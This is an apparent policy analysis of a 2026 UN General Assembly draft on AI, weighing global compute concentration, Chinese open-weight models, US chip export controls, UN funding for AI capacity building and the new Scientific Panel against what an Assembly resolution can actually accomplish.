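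The Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries, or 33 according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. More than 150 countries have almost no access to the computing power needed to train modern models. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the same Oxford data, counts 24 countries with computing power suitable for training. The Oxford study covered only large cloud companies, so it misses clusters that a government or firm runs for itself. A company can also rent computing power abroad, though *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists the drawbacks for African users: slow connections, higher data costs and legal uncertainty about who controls the data.

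Western countries other than the United States have much less control over AI than the phrase "Western grip" suggests. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters. Europe attracts more private investment than China but produced only two notable models in 2025. Its strongest position is in chipmaking equipment, through the Dutch company ASML.

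Epoch AI estimated, from data on who had acquired chips, that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of this capacity to others, but they set the price and terms, and American law applies to them.

### China and open-weight models

China's AI models are the strongest evidence against the idea that the West controls AI. In March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in performance rankings, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). American companies have since released stronger models, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and are only months behind the best closed ones. Alibaba produced 11 notable models in 2025, compared with Google's 12 and OpenAI's 19.

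A ministry that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with Beijing get worse. The Panel rated the control that open-weight models give outsiders as "medium", because users can adapt such a model but cannot reproduce it without the training code and data. Stanford HAI found that only four of 95 notable models in 2025 came with open-source training code. The company that made the model can also keep the next version closed.

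China is much weaker in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could drop to around 1% by 2028. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

A developing country that wants a capable model it can run itself will probably choose a Chinese one, and will probably run it on American chips. Chinese companies have already loosened American control over models by publishing their models' weights, which no UN resolution required.

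### Who takes part in making the rules

A state can influence the rules for AI without owning chips or models, so participation in rule-making has to be measured separately. The most widely cited figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General. The group examined seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN, from bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, and found that 118 of the 193 UN members, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, attributes much of the political pressure for the November vote to this exclusion.

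The number is limited because it depends on which seven initiatives the group chose and leaves out the UN, where every member has a vote. The Panel repeated the figure in July 2026, but by then it was almost two years old and participation had grown. Most UN members sent delegations to the first Dialogue. Eight of the Panel's 40 members come from African countries, including Burkina Faso, one of the draft's co-sponsors. A growing number of developing countries also have their own policies to defend in such meetings. Stanford HAI reported that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024.

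These gains are mostly in forums where governments discuss AI rather than make rules for it. A declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 shows the difference. Twenty-two countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems before release and raised the idea of an international oversight body, Mills reported. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, and most of the companies that the 22 countries wanted to test were outside their jurisdiction.

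The European Union has gained more influence by regulating access to its market. Its AI Act applies to systems used in the EU wherever their developers are, and fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. India and Brazil, which both voted for Russia's draft, have large enough markets to try something similar. Small countries such as Zambia and Nicaragua would have to act through a regional bloc, because a company could stop serving any one of them.

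### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Governments can ignore Assembly recommendations, but a resolution may still contribute to international law if it shows what states believe the law already requires. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions condemning their use were not enough to prove such a belief, noting that many states had voted against several of them or abstained. Russia's draft would be even weaker evidence, because more states opposed it or abstained than voted for it, and no account suggests that it presents technology transfer or digital sovereignty as existing law.

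The Assembly also approves the UN's regular budget and divides the cost among the members, who have a legal duty to pay. It can therefore use a resolution to order a study, set up a committee or approve staff even when powerful states object.

The UN's work on tax is the best example from the Second Committee of a contested resolution leading to treaty negotiations that most rich countries had not wanted. In 2023, African states sponsored a text, reported in the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*, which stressed that tax cooperation should be universal and consider the needs of developing countries. It passed despite 48 votes against and set up a committee to outline a UN tax convention. Only nine states opposed the follow-up text in 2024, according to the United Nations. Governments are now negotiating the convention, though the United States walked out of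 the talks in 2025. The convention will bind only the states that join it.

Russia's draft could follow the same path as the tax text only if its supporters added a good deal to it. The tax text had the African Group's support, received 46 more votes than Russia's draft, and gave a new committee a specific job.

Wording can also have an effect later. The High-Level Advisory Body recommended the Panel, and governments from every region then accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325. Repeating a demand is much less effective when the government that would have to act rejects it. The Assembly has called for an end to the US embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, by majorities far larger than Russia's, and the embargo is still in place.

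### Technology transfer

The request for technology transfer is the part of Russia's draft least likely to change anything, because it is addressed mainly to governments that rejected the draft or could not vote on it. The United States, whose law governs Nvidia's exports, and the Netherlands, whose law governs ASML's, both voted against it. TSMC is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and had no vote.

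China is the important exception, because it voted in favour and has technology that other countries want. A developing country could cite that vote when asking China for engineers, training or better terms. But Chinese companies already give models away, and China does not have enough chips for itself.

The Assembly could go further by creating a UN body to help poorer countries obtain AI. It set up a similar body in 2016, the Technology Bank for the least developed countries, which relies on voluntary contributions. The new body might negotiate licences for a group of small countries or buy computing time in bulk, getting them better prices than they could get alone. Rich countries would find this easier to accept because no company would have to give up its technology.

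A government that received free chips could not do much with them without a steady power supply. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* counts more than 140 large data centres on the continent, of which South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28 and Kenya 19. Technology companies prefer to build where the grid is reliable, but blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and even South Africa has had periods of scheduled power cuts.

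### Capacity building and the question of money

Capacity building shows both what an Assembly text can set in motion and where it stops. After the Global Digital Compact asked for ideas on financing, the Secretary-General produced a report in 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the options, including:

- bonds that raise money immediately against donors' later pledges
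- debt forgiveness for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity
- joint financing with development banks
- donations of digital assets from cryptocurrency exchanges
- grants that the fund pays out only when a project meets agreed targets

All of them depend on voluntary funding. In February 2026 António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to spend on skills, data and affordable computing power. He said in a speech published by the United Nations that the Assembly had encouraged him to do so. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that in July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon. A cheaper project, a UN-supported network on AI capacity, had moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for it.

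The fund's $3 billion target equals about one day of worldwide capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI put at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. That is too little to pay for a serious competitor to the leading American or Chinese developers.

The draft could still help countries use AI well. The Panel cites a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because clinics could already treat the patients it identified. A fund that trained health workers and paid for testing in local languages could make such programmes possible in other countries, even if they kept using foreign models.

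Spending on access can also strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN is making this concentration worse. The risk is greatest when donors pay for computing power, because much of the money would go to American suppliers. According to Voronoi, American chipmakers supply more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. A fund could reduce this effect by spending more on people and data, and by paying for open-weight models that users can move between cloud companies.

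Russia's draft could help the fund if it instructed Guterres to set the fund up or gave him a deadline, but according to the available accounts, it does neither.

### The Panel

The draft's support for the Panel has little practical value without money. The Panel's secretariat works under the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*, that office had secured only a few posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The UN was also cutting its workforce.

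In its first report, the Panel thanked four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. All three governments had funded the Panel's work before they voted against Russia's draft, which declared support for the Panel. The Panel therefore depends more on funding from governments that opposed the draft than on the votes Russia won for it.

A stronger Panel could loosen companies' control over information. Developers design most safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel can point this out, but it has no right to inspect a model or demand data. The Assembly could not give it that right over private companies, though national governments could pass laws that require companies to disclose information and let the Panel use it.

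### Company ownership and US chip controls

The reported draft would not change who owns the leading models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep these models' weights private, sell access over the internet, and can decide which countries to serve. Governments can restrict access further. The Panel expected national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models. It argued that wider access to computing power would make threats to cut off supply less effective and give suppliers new markets.

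US export controls are the most direct form of state control over AI. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to certain countries, above all China, and the government can refuse to grant one. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had nonetheless brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million top Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate amounts to roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

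Chinese companies could also legally get around the controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. In April 2026 Epoch AI said this was generally permitted, with restrictions on particular customers and uses. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect five days before the Second Committee's vote.

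The American rule affects other countries as well as China. For instance, a data centre in Malaysia that uses American chips now needs a licence to sell Chinese companies computing power above the rule's threshold, even if Malaysian law allows the sale. This is a clear example of what supporters of digital sovereignty object to. But Malaysia could not escape the rule by citing a UN resolution, because Washington could withhold the next shipment of chips. Malaysia would then need another supplier, and Huawei makes too few chips to supply it on a large scale.

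Most developing countries can buy some chips legally, though, and face bigger obstacles than export controls. Ending the controls would help China and Russia much more than it would help Zambia.

### What China and American companies offer

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate policy and build capacity, especially in the global South. Its capacity-building plan offers developing countries training and technical resources, and its Xiong'an Vision of October 2026 calls for more open-source cooperation, according to Mills. Mills mentions no budget, so it is hard to judge how much of this will happen. But China can back the offer with successful models and companies that know how to run them.

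A permanent organisation could also run courses every year and help a ministry after it has installed a system, which a single resolution cannot do. The disadvantage for members is that China would probably have more influence there than in the General Assembly, and the training would tend to favour Chinese products. A government could accept the help and still vote as it liked at the UN. China is likewise pursuing both options, having voted for Russia's draft and nominated a centre for the UN network while promoting its own organisation.

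American companies have offered far larger sums, as investments rather than aid. Stanford HAI lists Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge for AI infrastructure in India, Amazon's plan to invest more than $35 billion there by 2030, and a $5 billion deal between Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company Humain. Microsoft's pledge to India alone is nearly six times the target for the UN's global fund. Such projects bring jobs, faster connections and computing power to the host country. But an American company that owns a data centre there still decides how to run it, and American chip rules still apply.

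Some governments and local investors are paying for their own computing capacity. Brazil has pledged $4 billion, and India subsidises AI infrastructure. The Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa is leading a $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa, but TechRepublic's *Global Divide* notes that the project will meet only a fraction of demand. Countries that are too small to attract investment from Microsoft and too poor to build their own data centres have the most to gain from a UN fund.
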